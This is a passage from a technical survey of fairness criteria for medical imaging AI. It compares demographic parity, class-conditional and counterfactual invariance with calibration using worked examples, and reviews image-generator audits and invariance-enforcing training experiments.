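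Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, proved more generally that no fixed representation can guarantee demographic parity for every population, unless it allows only classifiers that give everyone the same answer. Suppose a classifier calls some possible patients positive and others negative. Then some patient in group 1 and some patient in group 2 must get different results, because if a positive and a negative patient are both in group 1, any patient in group 2 differs from one of them. If every patient at a clinic resembled the one from their own group, the classifier would flag everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

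A developer needs to know which population a hospital will use the model on, and a supplier's evidence of invariance covers only its own test data. Petersen and colleagues point out that the other statistical measures of group fairness have the same limitation.

### Balancing the training data

A developer could respond by removing the difference in prevalence before training. In the example cohort, keeping all 800 healthy patients in group 1 but only 42 of the 200 diseased ones would lower the group's prevalence to about 5%.

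In the balanced data, the bound falls to zero and a perfect classifier satisfies demographic parity. *Fair Representation* (2021) shows that a representation can then meet seven measures of group fairness exactly, which is impossible when prevalence differs. Zhao and Gordon also prove a result that favours invariance. The gap between two groups' error rates is at most the sum of the noise in their labels, the distance between their representations, and the disagreement between the best decision rules for each group. If the labels are reliable and the same findings call for the same diagnosis in both groups, making the groups' representations more similar limits the gap in error rates. The reply is strongest where the difference in prevalence comes from how researchers collected the data.

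If group 1 has more disease, the hospital's patients will not be balanced, and the model will underestimate group 1's risk. Suppose it gives a patient in group 1 a score of 0.30, which is correct for a prevalence of 5%. At the true prevalence of 20%, the odds of disease are 4.75 times as high, so the patient's risk is 67%. Correcting the score requires knowing the patient's group, which the representation no longer reveals. The representation also stops being invariant once the hospital uses the model on patients with the real prevalences.

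Balancing becomes harder as the model's output becomes more complex. A network that reports 14 findings would need training data in which each finding was equally common across groups, and a developer who discards patients to balance one finding may unbalance another. Models that outline organs have no single prevalence to balance, since the size and shape of organs vary with age and sex. Discarding 158 of 200 diseased patients also loses many images of disease, which are scarce in this field, although a developer can give patients different weights in training instead.

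Even when a disease is equally common in two groups, the images may be harder to read in one of them. Dense tissue may obscure disease more often in one group, for example, and a good model should be less confident about those patients. Marginal invariance does not allow this difference in confidence, because it requires the same distribution of scores in every group.

### Where equal shares are a reasonable aim

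Petersen and colleagues accept demographic parity as a possible goal when a hospital is sharing out scarce resources or deciding which patients to see first. A hospital with 250 places in a support programme might give 125 to each of two equally large groups, even if a model predicts more need in one of them. This allocates places without diagnosing anyone as ill or healthy.

Flagging equal shares of both groups may also be right when the recorded diagnoses are wrong. Suppose 20% of both groups in the example cohort have the disease, but doctors have failed to diagnose 150 of the cases in group 2. A model that correctly flagged the 200 patients with the disease in each group would appear to raise 150 false alarms in group 2. The bound measures disagreement with the labels, which harms patients only if the labels are right. A developer who relies on this argument needs evidence of underdiagnosis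 from outside the dataset, such as a second reading of the images or a more reliable test.

Parikh and colleagues mention another use, adapting a model to a new hospital that has images but no diagnoses. Matching the overall distribution of representations between hospitals doesn't require diagnoses, though it carries the same risk if the hospitals differ in disease prevalence. They also distinguish demographic attributes from technical ones, such as the scanner used, which developers generally do want to remove from representations.

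Even a hospital that wants the same share of patients in each group to receive a positive call does not need an invariant representation. Lohaus and colleagues cite a proof that, if the gap in that share between groups must stay within a limit, the most accurate classifier uses a separate threshold for each group. A hospital that records each patient's group can set those thresholds itself, openly, and change them when its patient population changes.

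## Requiring the same representation among patients with the same diagnosis

Marginal invariance causes trouble mostly because it lumps diseased and healthy patients together. Class-conditional invariance compares diseased patients in one group only with diseased patients in the other, and healthy patients only with healthy ones. It allows disease prevalence to differ between groups and guarantees equal error rates. But when prevalence differs, the same score corresponds to a different risk in each group. The requirement also works badly when patients with the same diagnosis are ill in different ways.

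### The definition and its link to equalized odds

With Y for the diagnosis, class-conditional invariance requires the representation Z and the group A to be independent among patients with the same diagnosis, written Z ⊥ A | Y. For every diagnosis *y*, group *a* and region S,

P(Z in S | Y = y, A = a) = P(Z in S | Y = y)

If 3% of women with pneumonia have representations in some region, then 3% of men with pneumonia must too. Among people without pneumonia, the share can be different, such as 1%, as long as it is the same for both sexes.

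Requiring the same representation distribution among patients with the same diagnosis implies equalized odds, just as marginal invariance implies demographic parity. The model classifies a patient as positive exactly when the patient's representation lies in a certain region. The share of diseased patients in that region is the sensitivity, and the share of healthy patients in it is the false positive rate. Both are equal across groups because, within each diagnosis, the representations have the same distribution in every group. This holds for any prediction layer and any threshold, so the groups also have the same AUROC.

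A developer can train a model to meet this requirement with the same adversaries and penalties as before, applied separately to diseased and healthy patients. This requires a diagnosis for every training image, and it guarantees equal error rates only as measured against the recorded diagnoses. If doctors have overlooked disease in one group, some of that group's patients recorded as healthy are ill, and the true error rates may still differ.

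### Why differences in prevalence do no harm

A class-conditionally invariant model can give positive results for 26% of group 1 and 14% of group 2, like the test in the example cohort. A model that diagnoses everyone correctly also meets the requirement.

A representation with the same distribution across demographic groups within each diagnosis can still reveal a patient's group, but no better than the diagnosis alone would. Class-conditional invariance is therefore a better target than marginal invariance for a developer who wants to remove only the demographic information that the diagnosis doesn't already carry.

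The property also holds when prevalence changes, because class-conditional invariance constrains the representations of diseased patients and of healthy patients, not their proportions. At a hospital where 10% of each group has the disease, the example test would still have a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, and 18% of each group would test positive.

Parikh and colleagues prove this assuming that diseased and healthy patients in each group look the same as before. That assumption can easily fail. For example, new diagnostic criteria that fit one group better would probably add patients with milder or less typical disease, so the diseased patients in that group would no longer look the same.

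### Why one score cannot be right for both groups

The example test treats the two groups identically, yet its results mean different things in each.

| Result | Diseased patients in group 1 | Diseased patients in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 180 of 260 (69%) | 45 of 140 (32%) |
| Negative | 20 of 740 (2.7%) | 5 of 860 (0.6%) |

Bayes' rule explains why every class-conditionally invariant model has this problem. For a patient with representation *z*,

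odds of disease = odds of disease in the group × P(z | diseased) / P(z | healthy)

Class-conditional invariance makes the likelihood ratio the same in both groups. For a positive result in the example, it is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The prior odds of disease are 4.75 times as high in group 1 as in group 2, so two patients with identical representations, one from each group, have odds of disease that differ by the same factor. The prediction layer receives only the representation, so it gives both patients the same score, which is wrong for at least one of them. A hospital that records the group could recalibrate the scores afterwards.

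The conflict disappears if the groups have the same prevalence, or if the fraction is always zero or infinite, which means the representation determines every diagnosis with certainty. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that these are the only two exceptions even under a much weaker requirement, that the groups have the same average score among diseased patients and the same average score among healthy patients.

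Their proof takes two equations. Let x be the average score of healthy patients and y that of diseased patients. If scores are calibrated by group, the scores in each group add up to its number of diseased patients:

800x + 200y = 200

950x + 50y = 50

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every healthy patient scores 0 and every diseased patient scores 1. If prevalence were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have other solutions. Kleinberg and his co-authors also show that scores can nearly meet all the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or prevalence is nearly equal.

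For yes-or-no calls, the corresponding trade-off is between error rates and positive predictive value (PPV). *Embracing Contradiction* restates a formula by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

where p is the group's prevalence. Suppose a hospital wants 69% of positive calls to be right in both groups and keeps the sensitivity at 90%. The false positive rate in group 2 must then fall to 2.1%, while it stays at 10% in group 1. Healthy people in group 1 would get false alarms almost five times as often.

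The size of the conflict depends on the difference in prevalence. For pleural effusion in CheXpert, prevalence differs by eight points between White and Black patients. A test with the same error rates as the example would be right in 86% of positive calls for White patients and 82% for Black patients, a difference a hospital might accept. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments by Bell and colleagues on 18 real datasets, in which the trade-offs were often smaller than the impossibility results suggest.

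Asking for marginal and class-conditional invariance together is worse than asking for either. If prevalence differs, only a representation that says nothing about the disease can meet both, as Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove. They also give a sliding scale. For a yes-or-no call, sensitivity minus false positive rate can be no more than

(gap in positive calls + larger gap in error rates) / gap in prevalence

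The example test is exactly at this limit, because 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 and (0.12 + 0) / 0.15 = 0.80. If a developer halved the gap in positive calls and kept the error rates equal, the limit would also halve, to 0.40.

### Whether calibration should take priority

Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) are among those who would put calibration first. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, they reason that a risk score is meant to estimate risk, so it is fair if it is similarly useful for every group, with similar calibration and ability to rank patients. They object to requiring equal score distributions among patients with the same outcome, because a model that gave every patient the exact true risk could fail this requirement. In their example, prevalence is two thirds in one group and one third in the other. The model gives all patients their true risk, is calibrated in both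 groups and has the same AUROC in both, but the distribution of scores among diseased patients differs between the groups.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, defends calibration with an example designed to exclude anything contentious. Each person receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and a random assignment to room A or room B. A program reports the label as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. Ten people in each room get heads, so prevalence is equal, yet the program misses one of the ten heads in room A and four of the ten in room B. It ignores the rooms, and no other program could predict better. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates do not in themselves make a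 prediction unfair, and that of eleven common statistical criteria, only calibration might be necessary for fairness.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt show in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that ordinary training, with no fairness constraint, produces calibration by group in many settings, and that the scores violate equalized odds more strongly as they become more accurate.

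One objection to giving calibration priority is that it can disadvantage diseased patients in one group. Suppose the hospital calibrates the example test by scoring positive results 0.69 in group 1 and 0.32 in group 2, and negative results 0.027 and 0.006. Diseased patients then average 0.63 in group 1 and 0.29 in group 2. If radiologists read the highest-scoring images first, diseased patients in group 2 will generally wait longer. If the hospital acts only on scores above 0.5, it will miss every diseased patient in group 2. Hedden would answer that the problem is how the hospital uses the scores, and that it could set a different threshold for each group.

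Hedden's example also deliberately differs from medicine, because the room has no influence on the coin, whereas a person's sex or race can influence their health. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply by Hertweck, Viganò, Heitz and Loi, who argue that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints.

Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that a calibrated score does not mean the same thing for everyone. Each patient belongs to many groups, and calibration in one does not ensure calibration in the others. In the example cohort, a score of 0.32 is right for group 2 as a whole. But suppose that half of group 2 are over 60 and that 40 of its 50 diseased patients are in that half. A positive result then means a 44% chance of disease for the older half and 16% for the younger half. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated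 in every possible group. This weakens the claim that calibration by sex or race protects individual patients, though it does not make such calibration worthless.

Kina and Petersen (2026) object in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that calibration by group ties each group's scores to that group's prevalence in the data. If most patients with a collapsed lung in the data already have a chest drain, a model calibrated separately for people with and without drains in effect uses the drain as evidence. They propose calibrating all groups to one common prevalence instead. If that prevalence is 10% in the example cohort, a positive result gets a score of 0.50 in both groups, and the conflict with equal average scores disappears. They suggest that this may be a better aim for fairness in general, though their experiments concern drains. The proposal is convincing for chest drains,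 but for age and glaucoma it would discard a real risk factor, so the choice again depends on whether the difference in prevalence will hold where the hospital uses the model.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the model's use is specified. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal rates of missed cases may be the right goal for a screening test that triggers a second look, whereas a score that a doctor reads against a single threshold must be calibrated to be usable. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* focuses on error rates because hospitals would probably use the models it examines for screening or triage. It also reports calibration, because a model that consistently underestimates one group's risk can lead to undertreatment of that group at a fixed threshold.

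### Differences among patients with the same diagnosis

Class-conditional invariance treats all patients with a diagnosis as interchangeable, but they often differ in severity. Suppose that 120 of the 200 diseased patients in group 1 are severely ill, but only 10 of the 50 in group 2. If the network places the severe cases from group 1 in a separate region, that region holds 60% of the group's diseased patients. Invariance then requires 60% of the diseased patients in group 2, or 30 people, to be there too. Only 10 of them are severely ill, so the network must represent 20 mild cases as if they were severe, while it represents no mild case in group 1 that way. Alternatively, the network can stop distinguishing severe from mild disease, which treats the groups equally but removes information that a doctor would want.

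Petersen and colleagues relate this to hidden stratification, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described in a 2020 paper on medical imaging. A single label often covers several distinct conditions or presentations that nobody has labelled separately. For example, Black and White patients tend to get different types of melanoma. Aligning the representations of melanoma across the two groups would force the network to represent different types of tumour the same way.

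Part of this problem comes from equalized odds and not from the representation. Suppose a test finds every severe case and half of the mild ones. If 60% of the cases in group 1 are severe but only 20% in group 2, its sensitivity is 80% in group 1 and 60% in group 2, although it treats equally ill patients alike. The hospital could lower the threshold for group 2 to find more of its mild cases, but this would cause more false alarms there. An auditor who finds a gap in sensitivity should therefore compare how ill the patients in each group were before blaming the model.

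Class-conditional invariance has the same problem as marginal invariance when tissue obscures disease in some images. Two patients with the same disease can correctly receive different scores, such as 0.9 for a clear image and 0.6 for an obscured one. The group with obscured images is like room B, where the labels carry less information.

No training method can recover information that tissue has obscured in an image. To match representations across the two groups, the network has to make the clear images as uninformative as the obscured ones, which is levelling down. Smola and Smola found a similar pattern in yes-or-no decisions on two income datasets and one on criminal reoffending. The best decision rule with equal error rates was as informative as the best rule for the harder-to-predict group alone, so only the easier-to-predict group was worse off. Their rules work on finished scores,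 so this is a best case, and training a network to align representations could also harm the harder-to-predict group.

### Matching representations, scores or decisions

Equal error rates do not require equal representations. The table lists four things a developer could require to match between groups among patients with the same diagnosis. For each, it shows whether the scores can also be calibrated by group when prevalence differs and diagnosis is imperfect.

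| What must match | Guarantee | Calibration by group |
|---|---|---|
| Representations | Equal error rates for any prediction layer, at any threshold | Only if the recorded group is added afterwards |
| Distribution of scores | Equal error rates at any threshold | Impossible |
| Average scores | None about error rates | Impossible |
| Decisions at one threshold | Equal error rates at that threshold | Possible for some thresholds |

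The last row does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which applies only when one output has to meet both conditions. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require the scores to be calibrated and the decisions to have equal error rates. They prove that calibrated scores can produce a given set of decisions at a shared threshold if, in every group, the chance of disease is at least the threshold among patients called positive and below it among patients called negative.

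The calibrated version of the example test meets this condition. A positive result scores 0.69 in group 1 and 0.32 in group 2, and a negative result scores 0.027 and 0.006. Only a shared threshold above 0.027 and up to 0.32 separates positive from negative results in both groups, which keeps the sensitivity at 90% and the false positive rate at 10%.

The range depends on how accurate the test is. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, it shrinks to between about 0.06 and 0.17. Removing information from a model therefore makes it harder to satisfy both conditions.

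Reich and Vijaykumar demonstrate this by simulating a lender's decisions with data on whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities. Their method gave creditworthy applicants a 73% chance of a loan whether or not they had gone beyond secondary school. A model without the sensitive features gave the two groups chances of 60% and 52%. Their method also approved more people who could not pay, but it cost the lender less overall.

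The method has two problems in medicine. It gives the same test result a score of 0.69 or 0.32 depending on the patient's group, so the model must either receive the group or infer it from the image, which invariance is meant to prevent. It also changes some people's scores partly at random, which a hospital would find hard to justify to a patient.

Several researchers have looked for a compromise. Kina and Petersen penalise only differences between demographic groups in the average score of diseased patients and in the average score of healthy patients. This doesn't change the backbone, so it works on frozen foundation models, but it doesn't guarantee equal error rates. If all diseased patients in one group score 0.6, while half of those in the other score 0.9 and half score 0.3, the averages are equal, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model finds all of the first group's cases and only half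 of the second's. Equal averages also conflict with ordinary calibration by group, as the two equations above show.

Nielsen and Stewart (2024) instead relax calibration to a weaker criterion they call Spanning, and prove that it can hold together with equalized odds in nontrivial cases.

Another option, support matching, requires only that any representation found in one group also occur in the other, in any proportion. The network could then represent 60% of diseased patients in group 1 and 20% in group 2 as severe cases, matching the true proportions. Petersen's team mentioned this and other relaxations in 2023, but wrote that nobody had yet applied them to medical images with convincing success.

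## Requiring the same prediction if the patient's sex, age or race were different

Matching representations or scores compares whole groups of patients, whereas counterfactual invariance concerns whether one patient's prediction would change if, for example, only her sex were different. The fear that started the debate was also about individual patients.

The requirement applies to how the model maps images to predictions, not to the distribution of its representations. An invariant model can still call 26% of group 1 and 14% of group 2 positive, like the test in the example cohort, as long as the extra positive calls come from signs of disease that are more common in group 1. This invariance should also hold at another hospital, because it does not depend on the mix of patients. Petersen and colleagues accept this in theory, but point out that such guarantees exist for changes with an exact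 mathematical definition, such as rotating an image, and that changing a patient's sex has no such definition.

### Two definitions

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, start from a causal model, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and an equation for each effect. It contains the protected attribute A, the person's other recorded features X, and background factors U that nothing else in the diagram causes. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person and every other value a′ of the attribute,

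P(Ŷ with A set to a | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ | X = x, A = a)

Both sides describe the same person. Calculating the right-hand side takes three steps: inferring the background factors U from what is known about the person, changing A to a′, and rerunning the equations with the same U.

"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer that predicts accidents from car colour. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. Suppose a driver's liking for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 for members of that race. A member who scores 3 has an aggressiveness of 2, and would have scored 2 if they were of a different race. An insurer that looks only at car colour would charge this driver a different price if their race were different. An insurer that also knows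 the driver's race can subtract the 1 and charge the same price in both cases.

Leaving out race therefore causes the unfairness here. Like the first insurer, a diagnostic model that sees only an image doesn't know the person's group, unless it can recognise it from the pixels. A model may therefore have to encode sex to treat the sexes alike.

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to predict only from things that the attribute does not affect. With a form that has separate entries, a developer can drop the affected ones. This is much harder with a chest X-ray, because sex affects most of the image.

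Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a definition for any attribute that an analyst thinks should not matter. If x(a) is the input as it would have been with the attribute set to a, a model f is counterfactually invariant when

f(x(a)) = f(x(a′)) for all a and a′

One of their diagrams fits diagnosis well. Arrows run from disease and sex to the image, and a dashed line joins disease and sex to show that they are associated but neither causes the other. Such an association could arise if a hospital recruited its female patients from a specialist clinic. An invariant model relies only on the part of the image that sex does not affect.

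Veitch and colleagues consider a new hospital where the dashed association is stronger or weaker but the arrows and the overall prevalence are the same. They prove that the invariant model that was most accurate on the training data is also the most accurate invariant model at the new hospital. An ordinary model that had learned the association has no such guarantee.

### A woman's chest X-ray, redrawn as a man's

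To apply either definition, someone has to decide what the woman's X-ray would look like if she were male. Sex affects the image in several ways, and a good model should ignore only some of them.

| What would change | Should the prediction depend on it? |
|---|---|
| Breast tissue | It should affect the model's confidence, because the shadow can hide fluid in the lower lungs. The shadow itself is not a sign of disease. |
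| Organ size | Yes, where the normal range differs by sex. |
| Body shape | Only to correct for how it alters the appearance of the heart and lungs. |
| How the disease looks | Yes, if the same disease looks different in women. |
| How staff took the image | No, although the patient's position can reflect how ill they are. |
| Traits that often go with sex, such as body mass index | Yes, if the trait affects the risk of this disease. |

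Whether the prediction should stay the same also depends on how much of the patient's anatomy the edit changes. Suppose a network detects heavy left ventricles, and a woman's measures 105 grams per square metre, which is above the ultrasound limit for women but below the one for men. If an editor gives her a male body but leaves the heart alone, the correct result becomes normal. If the editor also increases the ventricle's mass in proportion to the limits, to 127 grams per square metre, the correct result stays abnormal. A network that diagnosed every version correctly would fail an invariance test that used the first edit and pass one that used the second.

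### What follows from changing everything

Changing everything that sex affects avoids having to choose which effects to change, but Petersen and colleagues point out that it leads to equalized odds. In the diagram where disease causes the image, an invariant model uses only the part of the image that sex does not affect. Among patients with the same diagnosis, that part is unrelated to sex there, so scores have the same distribution in diseased men and women, and likewise in healthy men and women. Invariance therefore conflicts with calibration by group, as equalized odds does.

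That derivation keeps the patient's disease fixed, whereas Kusner and colleagues let everything the attribute causes change with it. A woman with breast cancer would probably not have had it as a man, so even a perfect cancer detector would fail their test. They accept this consequence. In lending, where someone may default because they lost a job to discrimination, they want predictions to rely on factors the attribute does not cause. If nothing else links the attribute to those factors, the predictions are independent of it, which is demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes that the two are equivalent in general. For breast cancer, however, letting the disease change would bring back the errors that demographic parity forces, so an auditor of a diagnostic model should hold the disease fixed.

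A model whose predictions stay the same when a patient's sex, age or race is changed may still not satisfy equalized odds. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited photographs of celebrities to change their apparent sex and trained classifiers to give both versions the same answer. When the task was to recognise blond hair, the share of answers that changed with apparent sex fell from 10.3% to 2.5%, but the gap in error rates between men and women grew from 47 to 51 percentage points.

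They attribute this to features such as hair length, which are correlated with sex but not caused by the facial features that the editing changed. Marks left by the scanner can play the same role in medical images. An edit that changes race but leaves those marks in place will not reveal whether a model relies on them, so the auditor would have to vary the scanner as well.

### Allowing some differences and blocking others

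A developer could instead require invariance only along certain arrows in the diagram, an idea Silvia Chiappa developed in 2019 as path-specific counterfactual fairness. For the woman's X-ray, the developer might let sex influence the prediction through organ size and the appearance of the disease, but not through how staff took the image. The comparison image would then show her own heart and lungs, imaged as staff would have imaged them if she were a man.

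Path-specific invariance matches the table above better than full invariance does, but it requires much more knowledge. The diagram has to be correct and complete, and separating the paths usually requires measuring every variable on it, such as heart size, breast density, position and severity of disease. Few imaging datasets record all of these. In 2023, Petersen and colleagues knew of no work that had applied path-specific invariance to medical images.

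Someone must also decide which paths are fair, and this is the same judgment as deciding whether to preserve a difference between groups. Jones and Glocker define the fairest model as the one that would perform best on a dataset, possibly hypothetical, with all unfair paths removed.

Unmeasured confounding can undermine any of these methods, a problem Niki Kilbertus and colleagues studied in 2020. Suppose the women in a dataset are frailer than the men because of a referral habit that nobody recorded. An image generator trained on this dataset will learn some signs of frailty as part of what "female" looks like, so its male versions of the women will look healthier. A model that correctly responds to frailty will give those versions lower risk scores, and an auditor will wrongly conclude that it uses sex. Developers of image generators usually assume that no such hidden factor exists. Xing,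 Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, say that real data probably violate this assumption and that observational data cannot test it directly.

### Race and gender as social categories

A more basic objection is that nobody's race or gender can be changed while the rest of the person stays the same. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart raised it in 2021 against the use of counterfactuals in machine learning generally. A patient's recorded race is tied up with ancestry, neighbourhood, income and how other people treat them. Changing only the entry in the hospital record would not alter the X-ray, while changing everything connected with it would describe a person who had lived a different life. There is no agreement on which features to change between these extremes. Age is less of a problem, since everyone grows older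 and repeated scans of the same person show what ageing does.

Researchers who generate such images have mostly replied by narrowing the question. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, treat race as a social construct, as Gichoya's team did, and call their race swap a "hypothetical and purely computational manipulation". Xing and colleagues ask only what an X-ray would look like if the patient were older or of the other sex. Jung and colleagues defined apparent sex by nine facial features, such as jawline and facial hair, and added makeup because their editing software tended to remove it. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) gives a more general defence, that using causal models forces people to state assumptions that other definitions of fairness leave hidden.

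It is reasonable to test whether a model's prediction changes when an image is computationally altered to look like it came from a patient of another race, but the result can't show that the model is fair to Black patients. The alteration changes whatever lets a network tell the recorded racial groups apart, and some of that comes from machine settings and the patient's position. If the diagnosis changes, the model is responding to something that differs between the groups in the data. Whether it should respond to that difference is a separate medical question.

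### How well image generators change one thing at a time

Current generators follow the three steps of Kusner's definition. They infer from an X-ray a code for everything about it except a few named attributes, change one attribute, and rebuild the image from the same code. Xing and colleagues trained their generator, RadCF, on CheXpert and then adapted it to the NIH images. RadCF controls sex, age, pleural effusion and view (whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front).

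No real X-ray shows what a woman's image would look like if she were a man, so the team checked the generated images indirectly. They ran the generator without changing any attribute and measured how much the image changed anyway. They also swapped an attribute, swapped it back, and compared the result with the original. Finally, they used separate classifiers to check whether each edit had changed the intended attribute and no others. The table gives results for sex swaps by RadCF and three earlier types of generator.

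| Generator | Classifier reads the new sex | Classifier still reads effusion correctly | Difference after swapping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 98.1% | 66.5% | 0.135 |
| Diffusion model | 74.3% | 85.4% | 0.072 |
| Image-space flow | 81.8% | 88.7% | 0.037 |
| RadCF | 96.4% | 80.7% | 0.073 |

The last column measures visual difference, where 0 means no difference. The generators that changed sex most reliably were worse at leaving the effusion unchanged. RadCF balances the two well, but the effusion reading was wrong in almost one in five of its images. The classifier may simply have misread some of these images. In others it may have used sex as a clue to effusion, though Xing and colleagues took steps to reduce such confounding. In the rest, the generator would have added or removed fluid, and an auditor who saw the diagnosis change would blame the model for a correct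 answer.

When one attribute is changed, others may need to change with it. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) compared three policies on CheXpert: hold everything else fixed, adjust everything statistically associated with the attribute, or adjust only what a causal diagram says the attribute affects. In their diagram, age causes effusion, and both reduce lung volume. Adding or removing an effusion should therefore not have changed the patient's apparent age, but it shifted it by an average of 9.7 years under the second policy and by 3.5 and 3.8 years under the other two. Even under those two policies, changing lung volume wrongly flipped the effusion status about 30% of the time.

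Following the causal diagram helps only if the diagram is right. The team tested this by reversing the diagram's arrows for coloured images of handwritten digits, whose true causes they had set. The causal policy then did no better than the worse of the other two policies in each test.

### Auditing a classifier with generated images

Ma and colleagues used an image generator to make Asian, Black and White versions of each X-ray, then applied a statistical test to decide whether a classifier's predictions depended on race. They tried the test on 100 classifiers for each of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. It flagged about 96% of the classifiers that depended strongly on race and about 15% of those that depended on it least. These rates look better than they are, because the true dependence on race is unknown for real X-rays and the team sorted the classifiers using a measure calculated from the same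 generator. On artificial data, where the team knew which models were biased, the test caught 96.1% of the biased models and wrongly flagged 22.0% of the others.

Ma and colleagues' checks on the images themselves are more convincing. A network's AUROC for separating White from Black patients fell from 0.98 on real images to 0.56 after the generator converted one group's images to the other race. Networks trained to tell real images from generated ones reached only 0.51 to 0.58. These checks do not measure whether signs of disease survived the conversion, and Ma and colleagues advise having radiologists review the images.

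An audit also needs a baseline to compare its results against. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) generated 16 versions of each patient's X-ray, covering both sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90. They trained an effusion classifier on CheXpert and tested it on MIMIC-CXR, where its prediction for a generated version differed from its prediction for the original 14.3% of the time. They then trained another classifier after removing most of the diseased men and healthy women from the data, which should have made it rely on sex. Its predictions differed 15.8% of the time, hardly more than the first classifier's. The 16 versions vary mostly in age, which may dilute the effect of sex, and editing errors could account for many of the changes in both classifiers.

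Xing and colleagues' test of view, which is not a demographic attribute, worked better. They trained ten classifiers on data with an increasingly strong artificial link between view and effusion. The share of calls that changed when the generator switched the view rose from 11% with no link to 47% with the strongest. The 11% is the baseline for how often calls change when there is no shortcut to find. The AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 throughout, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem.

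This kind of audit counts changed predictions, which does not require diagnoses. But it treats every change as a fault, including any that come from using age correctly.

### Training on generated images

Developers can also add generated images to the training data so that sex or view no longer predicts the disease. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, Ibrahim and colleagues created an artificial link between sex and effusion, then added one generated image per real one to cancel it. Adding causal edits of real patients' images raised AUROC on unbiased test data from 0.789 to 0.817, averaged over 21 combinations of bias and number of labelled images. New images from the same generator raised it slightly more, to 0.823, so the gain does not depend on showing the same patient twice.

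In the most extreme dataset, where every man was healthy and every woman had an effusion, neither method helped much. AUROC was 0.50 without generated images and at most 0.53 with them. The generator had learned from the same biased data, so it could not separate the effects of sex from those of effusion.

Xing and colleagues used their generator to add copies of training images with the view switched. With the strongest artificial link between view and effusion, switching the view changed 11.5% of the predictions of a classifier trained with these copies, compared with 59.3% for one trained without them. View is easier to work with than sex or race because staff can X-ray the same patient both ways, giving developers real pairs to compare with the generated images.

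## What happened when invariance was enforced

Researchers have trained thousands of models to hide the patient's group, and their results look contradictory. Some models made errors more equally across groups, with almost no loss of accuracy. Others lost much of their accuracy and treated the groups more unequally than before. The results differ partly because of the choice of test data, and a theorem explains why that choice matters so much.

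### Why removal cannot improve accuracy on similar patients

The theorem comes from Jones and colleagues and uses their division of an image into signs of disease (X_Z) and features of the group (X_A). A developer wants two things from removal. It should be effective, meaning that it takes out information about the group that ordinary training would have left in the representation. It should also be harmless, meaning that the representation keeps everything in the image that helps to predict the label in the test data. Removal cannot be both if the test data have the same distribution as the training data:

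1. Given enough data, ordinary training makes a network use every feature that helps to predict the label and ignore the rest.
2. If the training data are unbiased, X_A adds nothing about the label to what X_Z already gives. An ordinary network then ignores X_A, so removal has nothing to take out. Removal can be effective only if the training data are biased.
3. An invariant representation cannot depend on X_A, because X_A reveals the group.
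4. If X_A does help to predict the label in the test data, a representation without it lacks something useful. Removal can be harmless only if the test data are unbiased.
5. Biased training data and unbiased test data cannot have the same distribution.

"Biased" here includes legitimate differences between groups, such as the higher rate of Alzheimer's disease in older people. Researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test images, so the two sets are similar. In that setting, removing demographic information can at best leave accuracy unchanged.

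The theorem does not give the size of the loss in accuracy, which may be tiny, and a developer could still accept that loss in exchange for more equal errors. The argument's first step can also fail. Jones and colleagues concede that a network with too little training data may pick up useless group features, and removing them might then help by limiting what the network can learn. They doubt that this matters much for large networks and datasets. The argument also leaves out that when a disease is more common in one group, its signs alone reveal something about a patient's group. An invariant representation must then discard some of those signs too, so the loss is greater and the conclusion still holds.

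### When removal helped in 660 training runs

Jones and colleagues tested their argument on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs. They did 660 training runs, one for each combination of eleven dataset-attribute pairs, four versions of each dataset, five random starting points and three training methods: ordinary training, training with an adversary that hides the group, and training with a class-conditional adversary.

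The first experiments used random splits of the unaltered datasets. In all eleven combinations, enforcing invariance left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups. The losses were largest where the group was hardest to identify from the image.

The researchers then damaged the training data for one group. Depending on the dataset, this group was women, non-White patients, people over 60 or people with darker skin. The test data stayed undamaged, so the theorem does not settle this case.

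| Damage to half of the diseased patients in one group | Type of difference | Effect of hiding the group |
|---|---|---|
| Images made less sharp | Presentation | Better accuracy for the damaged group, if networks could easily read the group |
| Images deleted | Prevalence | Little benefit |
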